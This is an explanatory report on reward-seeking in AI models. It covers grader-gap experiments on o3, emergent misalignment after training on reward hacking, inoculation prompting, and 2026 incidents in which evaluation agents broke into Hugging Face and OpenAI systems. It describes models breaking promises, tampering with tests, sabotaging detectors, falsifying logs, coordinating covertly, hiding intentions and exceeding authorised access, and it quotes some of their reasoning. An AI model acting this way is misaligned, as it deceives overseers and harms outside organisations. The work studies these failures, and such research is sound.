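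A more direct test is to change what a model believes about its grader, but describing the grader in the prompt doesn't work well because capable models suspect they are being tested. When researchers tried this, one model decided to side with the users because it thought graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict between what the users and the grader wanted as a test, and wrote its code the way the users were said to like it.

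### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore put the beliefs into the model by training it on invented documents. They began with matters of style that have no right answer. For example, Python programmers can build a list with a loop, which takes several lines, or with a "comprehension", which takes one. The experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader prefers comprehensions, and another in which users prefer loops.
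2. A language model turns each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers.
3. One copy of the model under study trains on both sets of documents. A second copy trains on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

The documents describe only what the grader and the users like, not how AI models behave, because otherwise the copies could imitate the models they had read about.

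Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of the work, define the result as

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f).

Here f is a feature such as comprehensions, ¬f is its opposite, G is the grader and D is the other authority. The first term is how often f appears in the work of the copy that believes G prefers f and D prefers ¬f. The second is how often f appears in the work of the copy with the opposite beliefs. The table uses invented rates to show what different explanations predict.

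| Explanation | Comprehensions if the grader likes them and users don't | Comprehensions if users like them and the grader doesn't | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows the grader | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| The model follows users | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| The model likes comprehensions anyway | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Reading about comprehensions brought them to mind | 70% | 70% | 0 |

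The experiment needs the second authority. In early trials, the documents described only one, and the shift was roughly the same size whichever authority it was, so the researchers could not tell whom the model was trying to please. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and started using comprehensions. A model might likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards, but it has much less reason to do so when other documents state that users want the opposite.

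For most comparisons, the researchers convert the rates r to log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), before subtracting. A rise from 98% to 99% then counts for more than a rise from 50% to 60%, because it roughly doubles the odds. Without this step, a feature that a model already used nearly all the time would seem almost unaffected by the grader's preferences.

### The grader gap during o3's training

The main experiment used four versions of o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training, so the results don't directly describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another in pairs. They tested each of the six pairs on three matters of style, in both directions, which required 36 trained copies of each version.

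Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gaps in the grader's favour over users, the leadership and the law all grew between the earliest and latest versions. The gaps among those three stayed small and changed comparatively little. The trend towards the grader was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved a promise, but mixed on two other sets of tasks.

Højmark and colleagues take the flat results for the other pairs as evidence that the change was specific to the grader. But the same pattern could also appear if o3 had always slightly favoured the grader and only became better at absorbing documents. Its grader gap would grow, while if it had no preference between users and EU law, that pair would still show no gap. The researchers checked this possibility separately, along with the effect of longer reasoning, and found that neither adequately explained the rise.

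The researchers used the same method to test honesty, which matters more than quotation marks or loops. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although the task required that tool.

| Version of o3 | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
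|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The gap was again small early in training and large later.

The documents didn't make the late version more dishonest, since it had broken its promise at about the same high rate before reading them. The 9% is striking because that copy usually kept its promise even though it had read that the leadership wanted the task finished. The late version therefore usually went against the leadership's stated wishes in both cases, by lying in one and being honest in the other. Good behaviour in a safety test is thus weak evidence about a reward-seeker, because the model may be honest only because it thinks somebody is grading honesty.

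The model may have taken the grader as the best evidence of what OpenAI really wanted, since companies sometimes say one thing and reward another. The experiment can't fully exclude this more charitable reading. In one transcript, however, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, worked out that the grader would fail it for not finishing, and called its own plan "explicit deception" before carrying it out. The researchers chose that transcript as an illustration, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

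If a model pursues its grader's approval, punishing misbehaviour may not improve its motives. A developer who penalises broken promises might only teach the model that this grader checks whether promises are kept.

### Checks on models with known aims

A measurement like this needs testing on models whose aims are known. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. They told the model whose side to take, kept the examples in which it did so, and rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be its own aim. They then trained the model on the rewritten examples.

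On short Python problems, the method correctly identified all three models. When the grader and users had conflicting preferences about comprehensions, for instance, the model trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points. On the other three sets of tasks, though, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers note that gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before this training, and that the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. Its gaps had still moved towards users, so the size of a change seems more trustworthy than the sign of a single gap. This supports the o3 result. All four versions read the same documents, so a bias in the documents alone could not explain a difference between versions.

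Another check used two models that Redwood Research had trained independently. Both models had earned reward for code that passed automatic tests, and had learned to edit the tests. The table shows how strongly they followed the grader's preference about comprehensions, averaged over conflicts with the three other authorities.

| Model | Gap before reward hacking training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
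| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

A habit of editing test files wouldn't by itself make a model write lists the way a grader likes them, and the documents never mentioned the models' tricks. So the training apparently taught gpt-oss-120b something more general about satisfying graders. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's impression that it was slower to learn to seek reward. Kimi's results on the promise task were small or negative, but very uncertain.

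Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could monitor the gap during training. A sudden rise might indicate, before the cheating becomes obvious, that the grader is rewarding something the model recognises as unintended.

### What the method leaves open

The grader gap doesn't show why a model wants approval. The model might want it for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Both kinds of model follow the grader while it has power over them, but a model that uses approval as a means has no reason to keep earning it once the grader loses that power. In principle, researchers could test for this by also making a model believe that nobody will act on the score. A model that still followed the grader would be more likely to want approval for its own sake, or to be acting from habit.

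The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one family of models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an openly documented model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but did not find the effect. This is evidence that such training doesn't always produce reward-seekers, but a negative result is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a missing effect in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the recipe doesn't suit it.

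Most of the tasks were also short. Models didn't always recall the documents' claims while working, even if they could repeat them when asked directly, and the researchers expect this to be worse on long, complicated projects. More capable models might also realise that someone has altered their beliefs and hide their preferences.

### Why reward-seeking might spread

One training run can show that a tendency grew, but not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, verified it on several training set-ups and models.

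The earlier and simpler model in *Physics of RL* predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. To see why, suppose a model thinks about what its grader wants in a share p of its attempts. These attempts earn an average reward of A, and the others earn B. The overall average is

pA + (1 − p)B.

If training adjusts p through a number w, as it did for the robot that pushed litter under the rug, then a small increase in w raises the average at the rate

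p(1 − p)(A − B).

Training therefore pushes w up only while A is greater than B, and it does so slowly while the trait is rare. For the same advantage, the push is about 250 times weaker at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5. Meanwhile, the model gets better at the task when it doesn't think about the grader, which raises B. If B catches up with A before the trait becomes common, the trait stops spreading.

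Training in many environments can favor thinking about the grader over skills that work in only one environment. Suppose developers can run 10,000 training updates. If they use a single environment, the skills specific to it get all 10,000. If they divide the updates equally among 100 environments, the skills specific to each get only 100. But if thinking about the grader helps everywhere, and half the effect of each update carries over to other environments, this trait gets the equivalent of 100 + 0.5 × 9,900 = 5,050 updates in each. It therefore has far more time to spread before the local skills catch up.

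In *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win out. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies the number of environments required by about the same factor. The result assumes that reward-seeking has an advantage at the start and carries over between environments at least as well as local skills do. It also treats each attempt as either entirely reward-seeking or not at all. The post calls such assumptions strong and unrealistic.

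Variety in training environments can't by itself explain why a model would seek reward instead of doing what its developers want. As a commenter on the post points out, arithmetic also works in many environments. So does trying to understand the user's request. More variety favors all these general strategies over local tricks. Whether the model seeks reward or follows the developers' intentions depends on A − B. Thinking about the grader earns more reward if many graders have flaws that a model can find that way. If every grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, it may earn nothing extra and may even waste effort.

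Developers who vary their training to prevent failures like the one in CoinRun may therefore encourage reward-seeking if their graders are flawed. The o3 experiment can't confirm this, because it followed a single run and didn't compare more varied training with less. Researchers could test the prediction by training copies of one model with equal computing power, varying the number of environments and the accuracy of the graders, and measuring the grader gap in each copy.

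## Whether learning to cheat leads models to act against their developers

A model can follow its grader's preferences without harming anyone. But in November 2025, Anthropic described a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. The paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, is the central evidence that gaming a proxy can lead a model to act against its developers. "Emergent misalignment" means broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow training.

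### How Anthropic taught a model to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues started with a model that had only learned to predict text. They trained it on invented documents describing ways to fool the automatic tests that check a program. After brief practice on coding transcripts, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Claude's development, where the tricks worked. In another version, they described the tricks in the prompt instead of in training documents.

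In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with the same three tricks. The first ends the program before any test can fail, the second returns an object that is treated as equal to whatever the test compares it with, and the third changes the settings of the testing software.

Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic had to supply the tricks because Claude reportedly rarely discovered them unaided. The experiment therefore tests what happens once a model has learned to cheat, not how often ordinary training would teach it to.

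IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that every measure of misalignment rose sharply when the model learned to cheat, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in any other way. According to Evoke Security (2025), the model hid its real intentions in 50% of responses, and 12% of the time it sabotaged code in a way that would make reward hacking harder to detect.

In one test, the model was working as a customer service agent when a group of hackers secretly offered to free it from its restrictions in exchange for access to the system. It declined, but according to CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad*, it reasoned that this might be a missed opportunity to remove its safety constraints and decided that the risk of getting caught was too high.

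Some of this behaviour would help a model get high scores, since weakening a tool that detects cheating makes it easier to keep cheating. But the model also became more willing to frame a colleague, which wouldn't raise its score on any programming task. Further training with human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but, as Rogero notes, not from more complex tasks.

### Similar results from other training

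Anthropic's earlier paper *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues, studied whether models that learn to flatter users go on to more serious cheating, such as editing their own reward. In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), co-author Evan Hubinger discusses how models generalise from flattery to reward editing, and whether the reward-editing task was a valid test. The test's validity matters because a model might edit an easily accessible reward without any wider plan to oppose its developers.

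In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that bad behavior spread much more widely in models that had not been trained to maximize a score. They fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant gives users insecure code without warning them. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models, and that it did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code requested for teaching.

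*School of Reward Hacks*, by Mia Taylor and colleagues (2025), lies between these experiments. Its training examples were short conversations in which an assistant games a harmless task, often one that doesn't involve computers. Yudelson and Ivanov report that the fine-tuned models also cheated on new tasks, sometimes more seriously than in the examples, but only some of the models became misaligned in other ways.

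Training can cause broad misalignment even without teaching a model to cheat. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This produced some broad misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. The training didn't reward the models for a score, and the examples contained nothing harmful. The spread of misalignment seems to depend on what kind of character the examples suggest, as the role account would predict.

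### Permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented most of the spread with a simple change to the training prompt. When they told the model that reward hacking was acceptable, it still learned to do it but showed little of the other misbehaviour. This is called inoculation prompting, and Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used it to train its production models.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the result with Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and described the tricks in the prompt. When the prompt gave no permission to cheat, the models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on a combination of ten measures, including whether a model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. When the prompt called reward hacking "aligned behavior in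 this case", models still learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on these measures as models that had never learned to cheat.

Tan and colleagues illustrate the method with a model fine-tuned on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, though often still in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general tendency to speak it.

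Adding a term for the prompt to the litter robot's formula shows how this could work. The probability of some behaviour is then

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁽ʷ⁺ᵇ⁾),

where w is the model's standing tendency and b is the effect of the prompt. If w is −4 and the prompt has no effect, the behaviour appears 2% of the time. To raise this to 95%, training has to increase w by about 7, and the behaviour stays at 95% afterwards. But if the prompt adds 6, the behaviour already appears 88% of the time, and training needs to increase w by only about 1 to reach 95%. When developers remove the prompt, the rate falls below 5%.

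The prompt has to describe the behaviour. A similar prompt that mentioned writing code, but not the flaws in it, didn't prevent emergent misalignment. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Alice" inoculated the model against writing in capitals only after the model had learned this connection.

A model can keep the specific habit it was trained on even if it doesn't misbehave more widely. Tan and colleagues' models still wrote insecure code after training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", perhaps because the prompt explained malice in general but not that particular habit. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), uses narrower instructions, such as telling the model that its code should work only on the provided test case.

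### What permission changes

Jose and Stastny's models faced the same flawed tests and could earn the same reward whether or not they had permission to cheat. If pursuing a flawed proxy were enough to make a model hostile, permission should have made no difference.

The role account explains the difference better. Cheating that the prompt allows, like bad advice that a user has asked for, is little evidence of a deceitful character, so rewarding it doesn't necessarily strengthen that character. Similarly, people can bluff at poker without coming to think of themselves as liars.

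MacDiarmid and colleagues, quoted in CyberScoop, saw some support for another explanation, that models which learn to cheat "may develop reward-related goals" and pursue them elsewhere. Such goals may well have formed, but the models that had permission to cheat also earned their reward by cheating, so wanting reward can't by itself explain why only the models without permission became broadly misaligned.

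Jose and Stastny tested whether a model that learns to cheat becomes hostile because it believes it has done something wrong. They tried to change that belief beforehand by training Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. One document retold the story of the boat that drove in circles as the start of a great success in AI safety. After this training, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, and was more approving of its own cheating.

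After learning to cheat, models trained on the documents scored higher for misalignment (0.37 to 0.55) than models not trained on them (0.25 to 0.36), so the documents didn't protect the model. The documents had made the model somewhat worse on the test about the monitoring system even before it learned to cheat, but the difference in scores remained when the researchers left that test out.

Documents could still influence what the model learned from cheating. In another run, the documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, and after learning to cheat, the model gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny think it is easier to create a new association than to override the existing one between cheating and malice, which the model probably picked up from its original training text.

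The "conclusion" a model draws about itself therefore differs from the opinion it gives when asked. It may be closer to a learned association, which a prompt could override while the model was cheating but the 56,000 invented documents could not. The evidence comes from one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or more specific collection of documents might have worked.

### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

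Inoculated models can also look safer than they are. Dubiński and colleagues took models whose emergent misalignment had apparently disappeared and asked them questions that resembled the training data. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient | 0% when the user is bored on a road trip | 8.7% when the user is bored on a fishing trip |
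| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% good answers | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer has to look like Python code |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 good answers | 0.1% | 0.4% with the same cue |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for teaching | Almost 0% | 7.1% when the user mentions preparing a class |

The last row qualifies Betley and colleagues' finding that a legitimate reason for insecure code prevents misalignment from spreading. In GPT-4.1, the legitimate reason had become a cue for misbehaviour, but GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 0.3% of the same questions.

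Inoculation prompts can become cues in the same way. In the numerical example above, putting the prompt back would return the behaviour to 95%. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar effect after training GPT-4.1 on harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography. When asked its name in the training format, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Training with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character during roleplay reduced this to almost nothing in most runs, but the rate was close to 100% when the test included that prompt. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes triggered this answer, which the simple formula doesn't predict.

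The problem may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. After GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, similar or opposite prompts no longer triggered misaligned answers. The exact inoculation prompt still triggered them 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

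This seriously limits inoculation as a safeguard, because developers can't test every possible cue. It is less of a problem for the argument about causes. A question about a fishing trip offers no better chance of a high score than one about a road trip, so a model that turns malicious only when asked about the fishing trip isn't doing it for reward.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Other teams have had mixed success in reproducing Anthropic's result.

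| Experiment | How the model knew the tricks | Wider misbehaviour | Effect of permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Documents or prompt | Strong | Removed most of it |
| Jose and Stastny | Prompt, in some runs after documents | Clear | Removed most of it |
| Golechha and colleagues | Documents, prompt or both | Inconsistent | Unclear |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Discovered them in training | Almost none | Not tested |

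Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained openly available models of four sizes. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the tricks, but their average misalignment over six tests was only about 4–6% even in the worst runs. When documents replaced the hints in the prompt, the two Olmo models reached about 6–13%. Most of that came from a single test in which a model could frame a colleague. One model did so 65% of the time. The team used a stricter judge because the original judge had counted confused or meaningless answers from small models as misaligned.

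Their trial of inoculation prompting was no more encouraging. On two of the tests, models trained with inoculation prompts were the most misaligned. But the trial was small and used one of the weaker models, which had little misalignment to prevent.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on many kinds of programming tasks without telling them about any ways to cheat. Both learned to cheat often. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and sometimes replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also sought reward more than before in other tests. But their scores on Anthropic's six misalignment tests stayed close to zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before this training.

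Yudelson and Ivanov tried forbidding the cheating, which might be expected to increase the spread of misbehaviour if permission prevents it. Partway through training, they added prompts that called cheating "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable". The models cheated less for a while, then went back to it, and showed no wider misbehaviour. This counts against a simple version of the role account, in which any cheating that a model recognises as wrong makes it malicious. However, the models never mentioned the prohibition in their reasoning, and may have learned to ignore it.

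One possible explanation is that documents and hints present "reward hacking" as a single trait with a bad reputation, while a model that finds many tricks by itself learns only a set of techniques. The choice of model isn't enough to explain the result, since both models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on examples like Betley and colleagues'. Yudelson and Ivanov also say their training may have been too short or too narrow. A commenter on their post asked whether the misbehaviour would appear in prompts more like the training tasks, as in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. Another comment describes several earlier failed, unpublished attempts, so published results may make the effect look more reliable than it is.

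The negative result is as informative about the larger question as Anthropic's positive one. These models pursued a substitute objective more than before, using methods that one of them openly called cheating, but they did not become hostile to people in general.

Models that learn to cheat could still become dangerous if they were more capable. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a later experiment with a much stronger model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus. Anthropic trained it at large scale on many real training tasks that were open to reward hacking, to approximate what might plausibly happen if a developer made little effort to prevent such hacking. In simulated tests, the model escaped from its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked internal and outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper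 with its reward and to help with extremely dangerous requests.

Helping with such requests doesn't raise a test score, so some of this looks like the broad misalignment in the earlier experiments. Broad misalignment isn't needed to explain stealing the answer key, which is cheating by a model with more ways to cheat. Inoculation is meant to stop cheating from leading to other misbehaviour, so it may do little to prevent harm that a model causes while cheating.

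## What the AI break-ins of 2026 show about motive

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, with the usual safeguards switched off, and the agents were supposed to work in isolation. Agents also compromised some of OpenAI's own systems.

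The agents' written reasoning and messages to one another survive, so others could study what the agents were trying to achieve. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

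### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to obtain a secret code, the "flag". Some of the tasks are accidentally impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% are, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

In late June, agents taking the same test had already gained administrator control of an internal OpenAI service, which their activity then overloaded. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7. The next day, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a note where other agents could find it, asking for ideas. About 1,200 agents eventually used that location as a message board, although none had permission to communicate. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

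About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked on July 11. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They reached private data and gained extensive control of Hugging Face's systems before the company shut them out on July 13. On July 19, agents took high-level control of parts of OpenAI's research systems. This set off an alert, and the next day OpenAI realised that its agents were probably behind the break-in Hugging Face had already made public.

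### A check that wasn't there

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions, but METR found that most of them seemed more interested in how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal flags. But their instructions said they would fail if they used any flaw other than the given one, and after reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, they believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check. So they wanted a way to make a flag look honestly earned, and hoped Hugging Face held records that would help.

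METR had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
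| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents broke in mainly because of the scorer, and about 30 mainly for solutions or records. METR didn't inspect these labels closely and thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent could also study someone else's attempt to learn about the scorer. The table therefore doesn't rule out that some agents wanted answers.

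The agents spent days trying to get around a check that they expected the scorer to make, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. Any of them could have passed by submitting the flag.

This is strong evidence that the agents acted on their beliefs about scoring. An agent that simply submitted whatever code it found out of habit would have submitted the flag. One that wanted to follow its instructions would have stopped or said that the task was impossible. The late version of o3 in the grader-gap experiment similarly kept or broke a promise depending on what it believed the grader rewarded.

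The agents also tried to falsify their own records. METR found altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, and the alterations all appear to have been small trials. When agents explained why they wanted to alter records, they talked about fooling the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts in which METR found the alterations.

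### What they knew

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, but kept using access it shouldn't have had. A third wanted to email a researcher for permission to see a dataset and asked the board first, then dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person.

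None of the agents told a human what was going on. METR's search found only three to six that considered doing so. Some of these thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one.

### Agents that gave up their own chance

Many of the agents on the board shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and METR saw no sign of agents using the others' work without contributing. Simple score-seeking doesn't easily explain this, because a simple score-seeker has no reason to care whether another copy passes.

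Some agents went further and ran experiments that could end their own run or ruin their task, because the results might help the other agents. For example, an agent could learn certain facts about the scorer only after submitting its work, when it could no longer use them. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to volunteer. One volunteer had a very large budget left but agreed to finish early, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

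That remark shows why the sacrifices are weaker evidence of selflessness than they first appear. Many volunteers had already seen their flag by a forbidden route and believed that the scorer would disqualify them for it. Suppose an agent has a chance p of passing if it carries on and none if it volunteers, and its experiment would raise the chance of each of n other agents by d. If it values another agent's pass at w times its own, it should volunteer when

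w · n · d > p.

If 300 other agents each gain one percentage point, n · d is 3. An agent that thinks it has a 2% chance of passing should then volunteer if w, the weight it gives another agent's pass relative to its own, is at least 1%. An agent with a 50% chance should volunteer only if w is above about 17%. A pure score-seeker has a w of zero and would never give up even a 2% chance, so the volunteers must have had some other motive, though it may have been weak.

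Concern for the group also had limits. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn.

### Score, teamwork or obedience

Reward-seeking explains the effort that went into the scorer, and OpenAI's training records make this explanation plausible. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent got hold of the hidden original, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

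Helping other agents may also have been a learned surrogate, since an agent that has learned to help its teammates might help any agent it meets. OpenAI had trained its models to divide work through an official collaboration tool, and the internal model's training particularly emphasised working together. Some agents improvised their own communication channels during training even without the tool, and training reinforced this. In one run, serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply, although unauthorised communication didn't become much more common overall.

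The agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. One agent that was asked to sacrifice its chance reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Deference would also explain restraint, such as the dropped email, and why some agents that noticed a problem reported it to the board, which they seemed to regard as a reasonable authority.

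These readings are compatible. The wish for a passing score best explains what the group was trying to achieve, while teamwork and obedience better explain why individual agents worked on parts of the project that couldn't help them. To separate these motives, researchers would have to run the same model once without a score and once without messages from other agents. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model and restricted access to it.

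The nearest substitute is Anthropic's simplified simulation of the attack, which included a board where other agents had left notes on how to carry it out. None of the eight production models Anthropic tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward hack attacked it in 38% of runs. Suggestions from other agents were therefore not enough to make most Claude models attack, and training that rewarded cheating made a large difference. But OpenAI's models may respond to other agents differently from Claude models.

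OpenAI also reports that agents taking ExploitGym can be over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they have the instructions and software that OpenAI's products use. This fits the view that unclear instructions cause much misbehaviour. But a score-seeker might behave the same way if it took stricter instructions as a sign of stricter grading.

METR's evidence has other weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the reading. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The investigators studied only agents that had used the board, a small share of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched. The scope METR agreed with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would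 have done worse things in other circumstances.

### Models that explained away the evidence

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In each, a model was looking for a flag in a fictional exercise and had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Each model worked alone, so these cases show what can happen without a message board.

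Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September 2026 and now says it relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs. It tested those statements by rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence.

| Model | What it took its targets to be | What stopped it in reruns |
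|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | A flat statement that the target was on the real internet |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | Permission to give up without a penalty, in reruns from when its target went down |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | A note from the operator prohibiting access |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | No reruns, but it had tried to give up eight times |

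In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository and used what it obtained to enter a real security company's database. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence in isolation, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1% of them.

Stronger evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 said more than what it did. When Anthropic added signs of this just before the model committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued its unauthorised actions about as often as before. When told outright that the internet was real, it never published the software by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

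This suggests that the model was biased towards finishing its task rather than indifferent to harm in every case. Momentum also seems to have mattered. Reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it in 90% of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

The internal research model's behaviour gives more reason to doubt that it had a strong drive to get the flag at any cost. When its assigned target went down, it had no approved way to continue and began exploring. Anthropic reran the transcript from that point and let the model end the task without a penalty, and it gave up within four turns every time. In reruns from a later point, when it was working out whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. A model seeking a high score might accept that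 offer too, since stopping would carry no penalty. In the original run, the model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was a real company, but it did so in only 5.5% of reruns from that point.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. However, Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when told the operators wouldn't read them, and in 13% otherwise. The difference is small, but it suggests the model was more candid when it thought nobody was checking. Anthropic was also judging its own models, though it has agreed to let METR investigate independently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further case, omitted from this assessment, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

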